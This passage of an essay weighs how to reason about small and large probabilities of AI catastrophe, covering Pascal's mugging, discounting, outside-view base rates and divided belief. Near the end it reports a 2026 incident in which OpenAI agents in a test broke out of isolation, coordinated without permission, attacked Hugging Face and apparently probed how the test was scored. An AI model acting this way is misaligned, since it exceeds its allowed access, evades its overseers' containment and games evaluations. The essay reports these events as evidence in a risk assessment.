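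There is still a cliff at the threshold, close to which a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives can count for no more than a very slightly larger chance of creating one. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise discounting procedure, including this one, leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) raises a related difficulty. People who discount small probabilities are open to a money pump, a series of choices that together guarantee a loss, and she considers this a difficult challenge for them.

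### A ceiling on value

Another way to be timid is to keep expected value but deny that value can grow without limit. Suppose that extra happy days, however many, can never be worth more than a million times as much as one. A one-in-10-quadrillion chance of them is then worth at most a ten-billionth of a happy day, and Pascal has no reason to pay. Kosonen shows that the standard axioms of expected utility theory already require such a limit.

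However, the results near the ceiling are strange. Beckstead and Thomas describe two bets on a fair coin. In the first, heads brings 10¹⁰ years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10⁸⁰ years and tails brings an hour and one second. If 10¹⁰ years is almost as good as life can get, the first bet is better, because the second bet's extra second of misery outweighs all its extra happy years. The ceiling also makes local decisions depend on distant facts. If enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago, total value could be so close to the ceiling that rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty would add almost no value.

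If the ceiling on value lies well above the value of the eight billion lives at stake in a catastrophe on Earth, it hardly affects the case for protecting them. It would affect arguments that also count trillions of people who might live later.

### Letting dominance decide

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes a different kind of rule, under which an option is irrational only if another option stochastically dominates it. At first this looks far too permissive. For example, the rule allows saving one life for certain over a 50% chance of saving ten, because the gamble is less likely to save at least one life and so doesn't dominate the certain option.

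Tarsney points out that uncertainty about the rest of the world can change this. Someone who cares about the total value in the world doesn't know what that total will be apart from her own choice. If each extra life adds one in a billion to the chance that the total reaches a given level, then saving one life for certain adds one in a billion, and the 50% gamble on ten lives adds five in a billion. If the gamble gives the higher chance at every level, it dominates and she has to take it.

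The mugger has only one chance in 10 quadrillion of delivering the prize, so his offer can't raise the chance of reaching any level by more than that, however large the prize. At the level in the example, saving one life for certain does better, so the offer doesn't dominate and she is free to refuse it. Most people would find this sensible, and it separates ordinary gambles from the mugger's without a fixed probability threshold.

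But the boundary depends on how uncertain she is about matters that seem irrelevant. Tarsney shows that any option with a higher expected value becomes dominant once background uncertainty is great enough. Someone unsure enough about what distant galaxies contain might therefore have to pay the mugger after all, for much the same reason that the gamble on Earth was the better choice in the two-planet example.

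Another option is to stop looking for a complete rule. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post replying to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that decision theory is a tool that fails when values are huge, and that people can set it aside without being irrational. This is a reasonable way to treat the devil and the mugger, but it doesn't show how huge the values have to be before decision theory fails.

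### Is the AI forecast a mugging?

Critics sometimes dismiss concern about AI catastrophe as Pascal's mugging. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* warns that people misapply the term to any case with very high stakes, even when the probability is not very small. A credence of 1% is 100 times Buffon's threshold and 100 trillion times Pascal's credence in his mugger. The median among AI researchers is 10%, ten times higher. Even the forecasting panel's 0.08% by 2030, which assumes slow progress, is eight times Buffon's threshold. Of the estimates already described, only Yann LeCun's, at below 0.01%, falls under that threshold.

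Someone who thinks 1% is far too high should therefore argue against the estimate. Calling the reasoning Pascalian doesn't challenge it, because 1% isn't a tiny probability, and the objection to Pascal's mugger is about tiny probabilities.

The relevant probability is the total over the period a plan covers. Dividing that total by day or by scenario can make a forecast seem negligible. Carlsmith's original 5%, spread evenly over the days to 2070, is about 1 in 360,000 a day. If a 5% risk consists of 1,000 equally likely scenarios, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000. But the woman with the pension will be paying in for decades, and any of those scenarios would stop her drawing it.

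### One in a million

The question is harder for prevention, because one person's chance of making the difference can be tiny even when the risk is large. Suppose that 10,000 people work on AI safety and together cut the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone from 5% to 4%. On average, each of them reduces the risk by one in a million, which saves 8,000 lives in expectation if eight billion are at stake. Yet a worker who applied Buffon's threshold to her own contribution would count it as zero. If all 10,000 reasoned this way, nobody would do the work and the risk would stay at 5%, even though they would all agree that it was worth reducing by one percentage point. Kosonen discusses such conflicts between what each person should do and what the group should do as "each-we dilemmas".

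Whether the worker has to count her contribution as zero depends on which version of discounting she uses. Under tail discounting, she compares a 5% risk of catastrophe with a 4.9999% risk. Both are far above the threshold, so nearly all of the difference counts. If she ignores every state of the world whose probability is below the threshold, she discards the one-in-a-million state in which her work is decisive. Two people could therefore agree on the threshold and on every probability but disagree about whether she should take the job.

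If one vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding an election, and the better government would be worth £1,000 to each of 10 million people, the vote is worth £10,000 in expectation. Few people would say that the voter had been mugged. The Forum's entry uses this comparison to argue that work on existential risk is not fundamentally different from more ordinary cases. The probability is one in a million in both examples, but the evidence for it is better in the voting example. Past elections and polls give some idea of how often a single vote is decisive, and the voter knows which candidate her vote helps. A safety researcher may not know whether her work lowers the risk. If she thought it had a 55% chance of lowering the risk by two in a million and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, her expected contribution would fall to one in five million, or 1,600 lives.

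A threshold could also apply to a whole life instead of a single act. Suppose a seat belt has a one-in-ten-million chance of saving a driver on any one trip. Over 40,000 trips the chance is about 1 in 250, so ignoring it every time would be a mistake. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* argues that when people consider a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse would want to choose the highest expected value each time. This argument suits seat belts because the trips are repeated, but a career in AI safety may be a single long bet. Even 50 independent one-in-a-million chances would give the worker only a 1-in-20,000 chance of ever making the difference. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seat belt isn't fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for one-in-a-million odds of a very large payoff.

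Applying the threshold to the group gives the safety workers a reason to act together, and it still gives nobody a reason to pay the mugger. If 10,000 people each handed over a wallet, and each had a separate one-in-10-quadrillion chance of a reward, the chance that any of them would be rewarded is still only one in a trillion. But a worker doesn't control the group. If the other 9,999 will do the work anyway, her decision still changes the risk by one in a million. It is also unclear whether her group is her own laboratory, everyone in the field or everyone who will ever work on the problem. This matters less for public spending, because a government decides for the whole programme at once.

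### When future lives enter

The case for the one-in-a-million contribution counts only people alive now, which isn't enough to justify much smaller contributions. With eight billion people alive, a chance below one in eight billion of preventing the catastrophe is worth less than one life in expectation. Under one set of published assumptions, about pandemics rather than AI, a $4,000 donation has a 1-in-125-trillion chance of averting human extinction over the next century, which is worth less than a ten-thousandth of a present life.

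Counting future people changes the result. As Tarsney recounts, Bostrom argued in 2013 from an estimate that the future might hold the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, reducing the risk of extinction by one in 10³⁰ would be worth 10²⁰ lives in expectation. Like the mugger's offer, this calculation multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous payoff, even though the probability of catastrophe itself may be 5% or 10%. Tarsney doesn't think it's irrational to take such a long shot, but he denies that anyone is rationally required to give up a good chance of doing substantial good for it.

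Philosophers still disagree about where, between one in a million and one in 10³⁰, a probability becomes small enough to ignore. A fanatic would ignore no probability, however small, and a believer in bounded value may think that 10⁵² lives are worth little more than 10²⁰. Yudkowsky, who named the problem, later wrote that people working on existential risk shouldn't argue from tiny probabilities of large effects, because projects with at least a moderate chance of success are available and should get the money first. His argument doesn't settle the theoretical question, and it assumes that such projects can be found. But where they exist, someone deciding how to help can compare them by their effects on people alive today, without deciding how much 10⁵² lives are worth.

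## Can a conclusion be discounted for being implausible if no flaw has been found?

The woman with the pension has read Carlsmith's six premises twice and can't find a bad one, but she still suspects that the conclusion is wrong. She doesn't have to find the mistake or accept the conclusion, because people often have good reason to distrust an argument they can't refute. But only very strong distrust would justify treating a 50% risk as negligible.

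### When being convinced is weak evidence

In Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls reading pseudohistory and finding Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history obviously correct, then finding the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, some almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, who contradicted one another about what had caused Noah's Flood. Most of them had to be wrong, so Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell a good argument from a bad one in ancient history. He now practices what he calls epistemic learned helplessness: he accepts what professors of archaeology believe, and if someone shows him a brilliant case against them, he agrees that it makes sense but doesn't change his mind.

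Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a credence, supports him. The new odds of a claim are the old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the evidence is that the woman finds an argument convincing. If false conclusions come with convincing arguments as often as true ones do, the ratio is 1 and her credence should not change.

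Suppose that before reading anything she gave an AI catastrophe a probability of 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999.

| Likelihood ratio | New odds | New credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 3 to 999 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 10 to 999 | 1% |
| 50 | 50 to 999 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 100 to 999 | 9.1% |

To reach 5% she needs a ratio of about 53. Even if every argument for a true conclusion convinced her, no more than one in 53 arguments for false conclusions could do so. Few people judge unfamiliar subjects that well. If she had started at 1%, a ratio of about 5 would be enough, so the ratio she needs depends heavily on her credence before she read the argument.

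Alexander limits his rule to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He also admits that only people without this defence can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. The rule also depends on having someone else to trust. Nearly all archaeologists reject Velikovsky, but AI researchers don't reject the forecast, and their median estimate is 10%. In *An appeal to people who are smarter than me* (2023), a content writer describes spending a month looking for an article saying that most experts dismissed the worst cases. She never found one, and compared her reading to getting diagnoses from about 30 different doctors.

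One commenter on her post warned that a forum devoted to such risks attracts people who already find the arguments persuasive, so asking there was like taking religious doubts to a Bible study group. The commenter recommended looking instead at a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. A layperson who defers to others instead of judging the arguments could therefore end up with an estimate below 1% or one of 10%, depending on whom she trusts.

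### Rejecting a premise without knowing which

The philosopher G. E. Moore held up his hands in reply to sceptics who argued that nobody can know there is a world outside the mind. He was more certain that he had hands than he was of the sceptics' premises, so he concluded that at least one premise was false, even if he couldn't say which.

The reply is logically sound. If a valid argument's conclusion is false, at least one of its premises must be false too, so someone who doubts the conclusion can keep that doubt and reject a premise. The woman could therefore decide that it is more credible that humans will keep control than that they will lose it, and lower her confidence in Carlsmith's premises to match.

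She can discount the conclusion without knowing which premise is wrong, but she can't keep calling every premise likely, because a conclusion must be at least as probable as all the premises together. To hold the catastrophe at 0.1%, she needs six estimates whose product is no higher than 0.1%. She could give each premise about 32%. If she still gives five of them 90%, the sixth has to fall below 0.2%.

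G. E. Moore could point to his hands when he rejected skepticism about the external world, but nobody can observe the year 2070. Denying that an AI catastrophe will happen is also a forecast, so it needs support. People usually appeal to everyday experience and the record of earlier predictions.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried to make the appeal to experience precise in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second score more. A beer-rating site corrects for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones at the site's average of 3.66. The same correction lowers the first restaurant's score to 3.97 and the second's only to 4.70.

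Karnofsky proposes similar treatment for estimates of how much good an action will do. The starting point, or prior, is the range of results that experience suggests. The corrected value is an average of the prior and the new estimate, weighted toward the more reliable one. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. Suppose the values of actions average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that one action is worth 10. If the estimate's error also has a standard deviation of 1, the corrected value is 5. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, the corrected value is about 0.1.

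The error in an extravagant estimate often grows in proportion to the estimate. When the error is as large as the estimate X, the corrected value is X ÷ (X² + 1). An estimate of 10 is then corrected to about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 to about 0.01. Pascal's mugger therefore gains nothing by promising more, and nobody has to choose a threshold below which probabilities count as zero.

However, this result depends heavily on the bell-shaped curve Karnofsky used for the prior. On that curve, a value of 10 is about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely than a value of 0, which comes close to assuming that no action has enormous effects. The philosopher Toby Ord, replying under the post, agreed that people should correct rough estimates but denied that this curve suits cases such as the mugger's. If the prior gives extreme results a higher probability, large estimates are discounted less.

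Karnofsky's adjustment also concerns the value of actions, not the probability of a catastrophe. A donor who hears that $1,000 will save a million lives should expect a large correction, but a 5% risk leaves less to correct because no probability can exceed 100%. His informal advice is easier to apply to the woman's case. He wants more evidence when acting on an argument would require more of him, and he gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of reasoning support. She might reasonably need a stronger case to abandon her career than to write to her MP.

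She should also ask how she came across the forecast. People who compare many rough estimates and choose the highest tend to choose one that is too high. This is called the optimizer's curse, and Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses it in connection with charities. Someone who reads about 50 possible disasters and worries only about the most alarming is prone to a similar overestimate.

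### A century of failed predictions

Taking the outside view means judging a claim by how often claims of the same kind have come true. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) collects predictions that technology would destroy civilisation, and finds that they first became popular after the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Later fears included worldwide radiation in the 1950s, mass starvation after Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* in 1968, exhausted resources and pollution after *The Limits to Growth* in 1972, and nuclear winter in the 1980s. Civilisation has survived, and AI is the latest technology predicted to destroy it.

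This record is a reason to give a forecast of 10% less weight, perhaps about half as much. Suppose ten earlier groups had each announced a 10% chance of catastrophe, and none had occurred. Even if all ten were right about the odds, there was a 35% chance that nothing would happen. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that such forecasters are right or that their warnings are always empty should now put the probability that they are right at 26% instead of 50%. After an eleventh warning of a 10% risk, that person should estimate the risk at 2.6%, down from 5%. Failures count far more against prophets who claimed to be certain, as Baldwin nearly did, because a single failure refutes them.

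The record is also less clear than a list of failures suggests. Baldwin was wrong about the end of civilisation, but the next war did bring the bombing of London, Dresden and Tokyo. Nuclear winter is predicted to follow a large nuclear war, and there has not been one. A warning will look like a false alarm afterwards if it leads people to remove the danger. For example, rich countries reduced pollution partly by passing laws in the 1970s, and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

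Extinction warnings raise a further difficulty, because nobody would be here to record one that came true. If humanity had died out in 1962, nobody would know that the pessimists had been right. Any list of past extinction warnings will therefore contain only failed predictions, however large the danger was. Survival still has some value as evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. Philosophers disagree about how much humanity can infer from its own survival. Ehrlich's famines would have left plenty of witnesses, so the failure of that prediction counts in full.

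Some people apply the outside view to their own lives by dividing any long-range forecast by five, because the world is complicated and specific events often don't happen. A 10% forecast becomes 2%. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1%, and of dying of cancer about 14%. People who know this still save money and have children, so, according to this argument, AI should change their plans just as little.

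The advice is better than the reason given for it. Karnofsky criticises multipliers of this kind because nobody has shown that their size matches the weakness of the estimate. The woman doesn't need the discount to justify keeping her pension, because her long-term plan led by 28 points at a 5% risk in the earlier example and would lead by 29.6 at 1%. The discount matters much more to her vote, because under the corrected version of Jones's model a 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP on safety and a 1% risk justifies spending nothing.

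### Absurdity and ignorance

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), Yudkowsky thinks that a sense of absurdity is a bad guide to the future in particular. He grants that it usually works, since most things that sound absurd are false. But he says it fails when a deeper law overrides appearances, as with a helium balloon that rises although nearly everything else falls, and when people ignore good abstract evidence because the result sounds wrong. It also fails over long periods, because everyday life changes so much in 50 years. In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for telling investors that he would soon send the human voice across the Atlantic.

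Yudkowsky claims that over the last few centuries people would have predicted better by saying "I don't know" than by relying on absurdity. A commenter objected that he had chosen his examples from things that came true, and that a fair test would include every prediction made in 1900. The objection is a good one, but it is still a mistake to treat "absurd" as "almost impossible". A sceptic who gives ten strange ideas a 1% chance each might offer odds of 99 to 1 against each of them. If someone bets £1 on every idea and one comes true, she wins £9 and loses £99. Strangeness is some evidence against a claim, but it is rarely strong enough to justify those odds. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the example of a man who hears about evolution and dismisses it as too silly to consider further.

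Other sceptics say that the future is too uncertain for anyone to make such forecasts. The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, that nobody can foresee the results of AI, and that society should press ahead. Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching, he argued, nobody would be reassured by not knowing what to expect. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* makes the same point about computer security, where it is a bad sign if engineers don't understand the system they are protecting.

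Alexander considers whether Cowen might be relying on a low base rate. Humanity has made perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, and none has killed everyone, which suggests a rate near zero. But more intelligent successors replaced human ancestors about a dozen times, and by Alexander's account they wiped out their predecessors every time, which suggests a rate near 100%. Choosing between these comparisons requires arguing about what AI systems will be like, which the outside view was supposed to make unnecessary.

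His own rule for total ignorance is no better. He thinks that somebody who has no idea whether "bloxors are greeblic" should say 50%. But if bloxors might be greeblic, flumic or neither, the same reasoning gives one third, so ignorance alone doesn't justify a high or a low probability. Cowen also makes a more useful point, that destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society holds together, so people who argue about the future for long enough become too pessimistic. If that is true, it lowers the likelihood ratio of a frightening argument, and someone who discounts the argument for this reason should be able to estimate by how much.

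People also cite single false alarms. Yann LeCun has compared fear of AI with old fears about coffee, according to algon33 in *The Doomers Were Right*. Alexander answered this kind of argument in a separate Astral Codex Ten post by listing dangers that people took too lightly, including tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. An example is weak evidence if the person offering it chose it because it fitted. To estimate how often warnings come true, someone would have to count them before knowing how they turned out, and Alexander doubts that anyone has done this. Zucker, in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, accepts that most predicted catastrophes never happen and that expecting little to change is usually a sensible starting point. He thinks this expectation is least reliable when there is no close historical comparison.

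### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the arguments directly. He doubts that AI systems will improve themselves so quickly that they soon become far more intelligent than people, because research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, one slow step can hold up all the others, and computing runs into physical limits. He also thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs much better evidence than its defenders have given.

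One reply is that AI could supply the additional researchers as well as benefit from their work, which might offset the growing difficulty of research. Another is that Carlsmith's premises require systems that beat the best humans at planning and strategy, and these could arrive gradually, without an intelligence explosion. A reader who accepts Thorstad's case should therefore lower her estimate for sudden catastrophes more than for slow ones.

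In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that a high risk of extinction can make prevention less valuable than it seems. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth 1, and the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. The expected value of the future is then (1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.2, or 4 centuries. Reducing this century's risk from 20% to 18% raises that only to 4.1, because humanity would still face a 20% risk in every later century. If the risk were 1% in every century, the future would be worth 99 centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 0.9%, would also add 0.1. In this model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds a tenth of a century however high the risk is.

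Defenders of large spending on prevention answer that the present is a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall sharply. If it fell to 0.1% a century, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 more centuries after surviving this one, and cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% would add 20 expected centuries. Some hope that well-designed AI will bring the risk down. Thorstad replies that defenders need to show that the risk will fall sharply, and that the astronomical value they claim depends on it.

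His calculation undermines arguments that rely on trillions of future lives. It doesn't make a catastrophe less likely, and it has little effect on the case for protecting people alive now, which Shulman and Thornley made without counting future generations.

### Turning distrust into a number

"I don't trust the argument" can be made exact:

risk = trust × (risk if the argument is sound) + (1 − trust) × (risk if it fails)

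Here "trust" means the probability that the argument is sound. Suppose the argument implies a 50% chance of catastrophe, the woman gives it 10% trust, and she thinks the risk would be 0.1% if it were unsound. Her overall estimate is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 0.9, or about 5.1%. This is roughly Carlsmith's original estimate, even though she is 90% sure that the argument is unsound.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Risk if it fails | Trust that gives 1% overall | Trust that gives 0.1% overall |
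|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 2.0% | 0.18% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 9.9% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 0.01% | 19.8% | 1.8% |

To bring 50% down to 1%, she has to be about 98% sure that the argument fails. To reach 0.1%, she must either reject it completely or also believe that the risk from every other route is below 0.1%. She can easily be 98% sure that Velikovsky is wrong, because nearly every specialist thinks so, but the same confidence is harder to justify about an argument that many specialists accept at least in part.

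She should check what the original number already includes. Carlsmith reached 5% by multiplying the probabilities he gave six premises, so his doubts about each are already counted, and the researchers who gave 10% presumably allowed for the chance that they were wrong. If she multiplies their figures by 10% because "each step is uncertain", she counts the same doubts twice. The formula suits a number that holds only if the argument is sound, such as the 53% that comes from giving each of the six premises 90% without asking whether the whole framework is mistaken.

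Model uncertainty can raise an estimate as well. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed this in *Probing the Improbable*, which discusses reports that particle colliders are safe. Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is one in 10,000. The overall risk is then about one in 10 million, or 100 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

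The same calculation applies to people who dismiss the danger from AI. LeCun puts the probability below 0.01%. If the woman is 90% sure he is right but thinks the risk is 5% if he is wrong, her estimate should be about 0.5%, more than 50 times his. Someone who trusts neither LeCun nor Yudkowsky has reason to move away from both their estimates, and has to defend her own.

Karnofsky rejected this method in his exchange with Ord. He pointed out that even with 99.99% distrust, the method still favors accepting the mugger's offer if the promised reward is large enough. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* makes the related criticism that such methods treat a guess and a well-understood calculation as equivalent when they produce the same expected value. The criticism is strongest for claims about the benefits of an action, which can grow without limit. A risk of 50% can at most double,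 so a fixed degree of trust does less harm when applied to claims about risk.

### A discount or a refusal to think

A reasoned discount can be stated as a number. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten put the risk above 0% only because zero isn't a real probability, and thought it too small to deserve a definite figure. That could mean 0.5% or one in a trillion. A country of 340 million people would lose 1.7 million on average at 0.5%, and almost certainly nobody at one in a trillion. The commenter may well be right, but a view that fits both figures is too vague to check.

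The discount should also give sensible results on past cases, including those in which the warning was correct. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Early in 2020 some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could pass between people, and treated this as a reason to relax. Assigning zero probability to anything unprecedented fails in both cases. Dividing the forecast probability by five does better, because it would have cut a 50% forecast of a pandemic to 10%, still enough to justify buying masks, and a confident forecast of famine in the 1970s to at most 20%. A few cases picked with hindsight can't show that five is the right divisor, but they are evidence against assigning zero.

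Finally, sceptics should be able to say what evidence would make them discount the conclusion less, preferably before it arrives. Some sceptics argue, in a line of reasoning discussed on Astral Codex Ten, that safety researchers worried about models trained with 10²³ calculations, then about models trained with ten times as many, and each generation turned out to be safe. Anyone reassured by that record should take notice when a model turns out to be unsafe.

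In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages without permission and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

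This is evidence for Carlsmith's third premise, that it is hard to build attractive systems that never seek power in unintended ways. The agents gained unauthorized access because it helped with a task. The evidence is limited because the test was about hacking and the agents showed no clear sign of wanting lasting power. It is weaker evidence on the fourth premise, because the damage was far below $1 trillion. The evidence is mixed on the fifth, that people would fail to stop such systems. OpenAI didn't identify its agents as the likely attackers until a week after the attack had ended, but it then contained them and later paused some of its training.

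If the incident raises the third premise from 40% to 60%, Carlsmith's original total rises from 5.1% to 7.7%. If the response also lowers the fifth premise from 40% to 30%, the total falls to 5.8%. A sceptic who doubted that AI systems would ever act this way should discount the conclusion less than before, but one who already expected people to regain control can keep most of her discount.

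## Does someone who accepts the forecast but lives as if it were false really believe it?

At a festival panel on AI, the psychologist Paul Bloom heard a computer science professor say there was a 99% chance that AI would make humanity extinct within about ten years. The professor was cheerful and got laughs by explaining how an AI could use bitcoin to bribe strangers into making a supervirus. Bloom asked him afterwards whether he was saving for retirement or his children's education. He avoided the questions, and Bloom suspected that the forecast had no effect on how the professor lived.

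Bloom suspects that the man doesn't believe what he says, because people act on their beliefs and the man doesn't seem to have changed his plans. Bloom never learned what those plans were, but if he guessed right, it would matter to everyone in the audience. A listener who raises her own estimate because an expert said 99% is relying on him to mean it. If he privately expects to see his children graduate, she should raise it by much less.

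Living as if the forecast were false is much stronger evidence of disbelief when the forecast probability of extinction within ten years is 99% than when it is 5%. At 99%, most sacrifices for old age aren't worth making, so there is reason to doubt that someone who keeps making them believes the forecast, although they might be planning for the remaining 1%. At 5%, a sincere believer and a sincere sceptic would pay into the same pension, so you can't tell from their pensions who believes the forecast.

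*Believing in Shmeliefs* (Levy, 2024) takes up the philosopher Frank Ramsey's idea that beliefs are maps by which we steer. On Levy's account, a genuine belief changes with the evidence and affects behaviour when it is relevant and the person has it in mind. Someone's unchanged behaviour is therefore evidence that they don't believe the forecast only if the forecast was relevant to the decision and they had it in mind at the time.

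### Insincere and improvised answers

Some people don't mean what they say. Levy recounts an experiment in which Schaffner and Luks showed Americans unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. Among self-reported Trump voters, 15% chose the Trump photograph, although that crowd was plainly smaller, probably to show support for their side. Other survey respondents give absurd answers for fun, and many more have never considered the question and make up an answer on the spot, which will rarely affect what they do later.

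This may account for many of the alarmed answers in the YouGov poll. It is a poor explanation of people who have studied the subject for years, though even their numbers can be less precise than they sound. Axios suggests that some researchers use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A researcher who does this isn't lying, but she may have no settled credence to base her plans on.

A harder case is a man who is plainly sincere about the forecast. Suppose he writes about AI risk for a living, gives loss of control over AI by 2050 a 10% chance, and has revised that figure twice when new results came out. While raising his pension contributions, he enters 2055 as his retirement date and feels no unease. He also deletes an email from his MP asking for constituents' views on an AI safety bill. This is divided belief, in which a person accepts a claim in reasoning and speech but feels or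 acts as if it were false. Philosophers have several competing explanations of it.

### Dispositions, reflexes and fragments

For Eric Schwitzgebel, believing something means being disposed to say, do and feel certain things. People usually have these dispositions together, but sometimes they have only some of them. One of his examples is a commuter who has read that a bridge on his route is closed but keeps driving toward it. Schwitzgebel would say that the commuter is in between believing and not believing. The writer is in between too, because he argues as if he believes the forecast but relaxes as if he doubts it. On this view, there is no further fact about whether he "really" believes it beyond what he would say, do and feel. This is a sensible way to describe him, but it doesn't explain why his dispositions stopped matching or what would make them match again.

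Tamar Gendler's explanation is that belief competes with "alief", an automatic, habitual reaction to how things look that combines an image, a feeling and an urge to act. Visitors who step onto the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon believe it will hold them, but their legs still shake. An engineer's report won't stop the shaking, because aliefs respond to appearances, not evidence. Conversely, the writer believes there is a danger but feels safe, since nothing in his kitchen looks dangerous.

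Feelings and credences do separate like this. In 2021 a machine learning student in London told an acquaintance that he was horrified, because he thought AI was going to kill him and nobody in his laboratory took the idea seriously. A year later he had quit his PhD and felt much better, but he still thought AI was likely to kill him. Alief explains his relief and the writer's calm better than it explains the writer's paperwork, because choosing a retirement date, unlike trembling, isn't a reflex.

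Andy Egan, Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have developed a third explanation, which is that people's beliefs are fragmented, so information can be available for one task and unavailable for another. Elga and Rayo point out that most people struggle to name an English word ending in "mt", although they know how to spell "dreamt". The writer's 10% comes to mind when he argues with a critic, but not when he sees a box marked "retirement date" or an email from his MP between two bills. Although fragmentation stops true beliefs from spreading, Egan argues that it can be useful to creatures who pick up many false ones, because it also stops a mistake in one fragment from spreading to the others.

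### Working premises

Michael Bratman and L. J. Cohen distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which means using it as a premise in a particular decision, however confident one is in it. For Cohen, believing a claim is being disposed to feel that it is true, while accepting it is a policy that a person can choose. A defence lawyer may accept during a trial that her client is innocent, though she privately feels he did it. In one of Bratman's examples, a man is equally confident that a chair and a tall ladder are sound. He sits on the chair without checking it, but he checks the ladder before he climbs it, because he would be hurt more if he were wrong about the ladder.

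The writer may be treating his pension like the chair. When he fills in the form, he accepts that he will be alive and able to spend money in 2055. If he is wrong, he will have spent less before then than he could have. If he assumed the opposite and was wrong, he would be poor in old age. He still gives loss of control a 10% chance while he signs, so he isn't contradicting himself.

This defence is easy to abuse, since anyone can call a habit a working premise afterwards. If the writer did adopt "we'll be fine" as a premise, he should be able to say so and name a decision for which he wouldn't use it. The MP's email is an obvious example, because the premise is reasonable for planning a pension but useless for judging a bill meant to reduce the chance that we won't be fine.

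### Beliefs for certain occasions

Less flatteringly, he may treat the forecast as a creed. Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, argues that much of what people call religious belief is a different attitude from factual belief. Factual beliefs, on this account, guide people in every practical setting, supply the background for other attitudes, and give way to evidence. WGBH (2014) illustrates factual belief with children who pretend that a lump of Play-Doh is a cookie but know not to bite it, and with someone who imagines a pet cat on Pluto and takes for granted that it will need food. People treat a religious credence, by contrast, as a guide to how they ought to behave. They can elaborate on it freely, and they defer to special authorities about it.

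Some evidence suggests that religious attitudes depend on the setting. Levy reviews studies in which Christians were more likely to bid in a charity auction on Sundays than on other days, Muslims gave more just after the call to prayer, and Hindus played economic games more generously near a temple. A critic could say that the writer's belief likewise depends on being at his desk. People who worry about AI also resemble religious believers in elaborating freely, with stories of paperclips and nanobots, and some defer heavily to a few founding figures. But the writer revises his forecast when new results come in, which is the mark of a factual belief.

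The distinction is disputed. Levy's *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs* surveys evidence that beliefs about ordinary facts also lose their influence outside the settings that bring them to mind. Even scientists don't automatically reason from the science they accept when they are under mental strain. Van Leeuwen's *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation* rejects Levy's account and defends the distinction. A review of his later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he has no systematic evidence of how many religious people are make-believers and how many are true believers, who don't set doctrine aside when it is convenient. Anyone who calls concern about AI a religion would need similar evidence of how many concerned people fall into each group.

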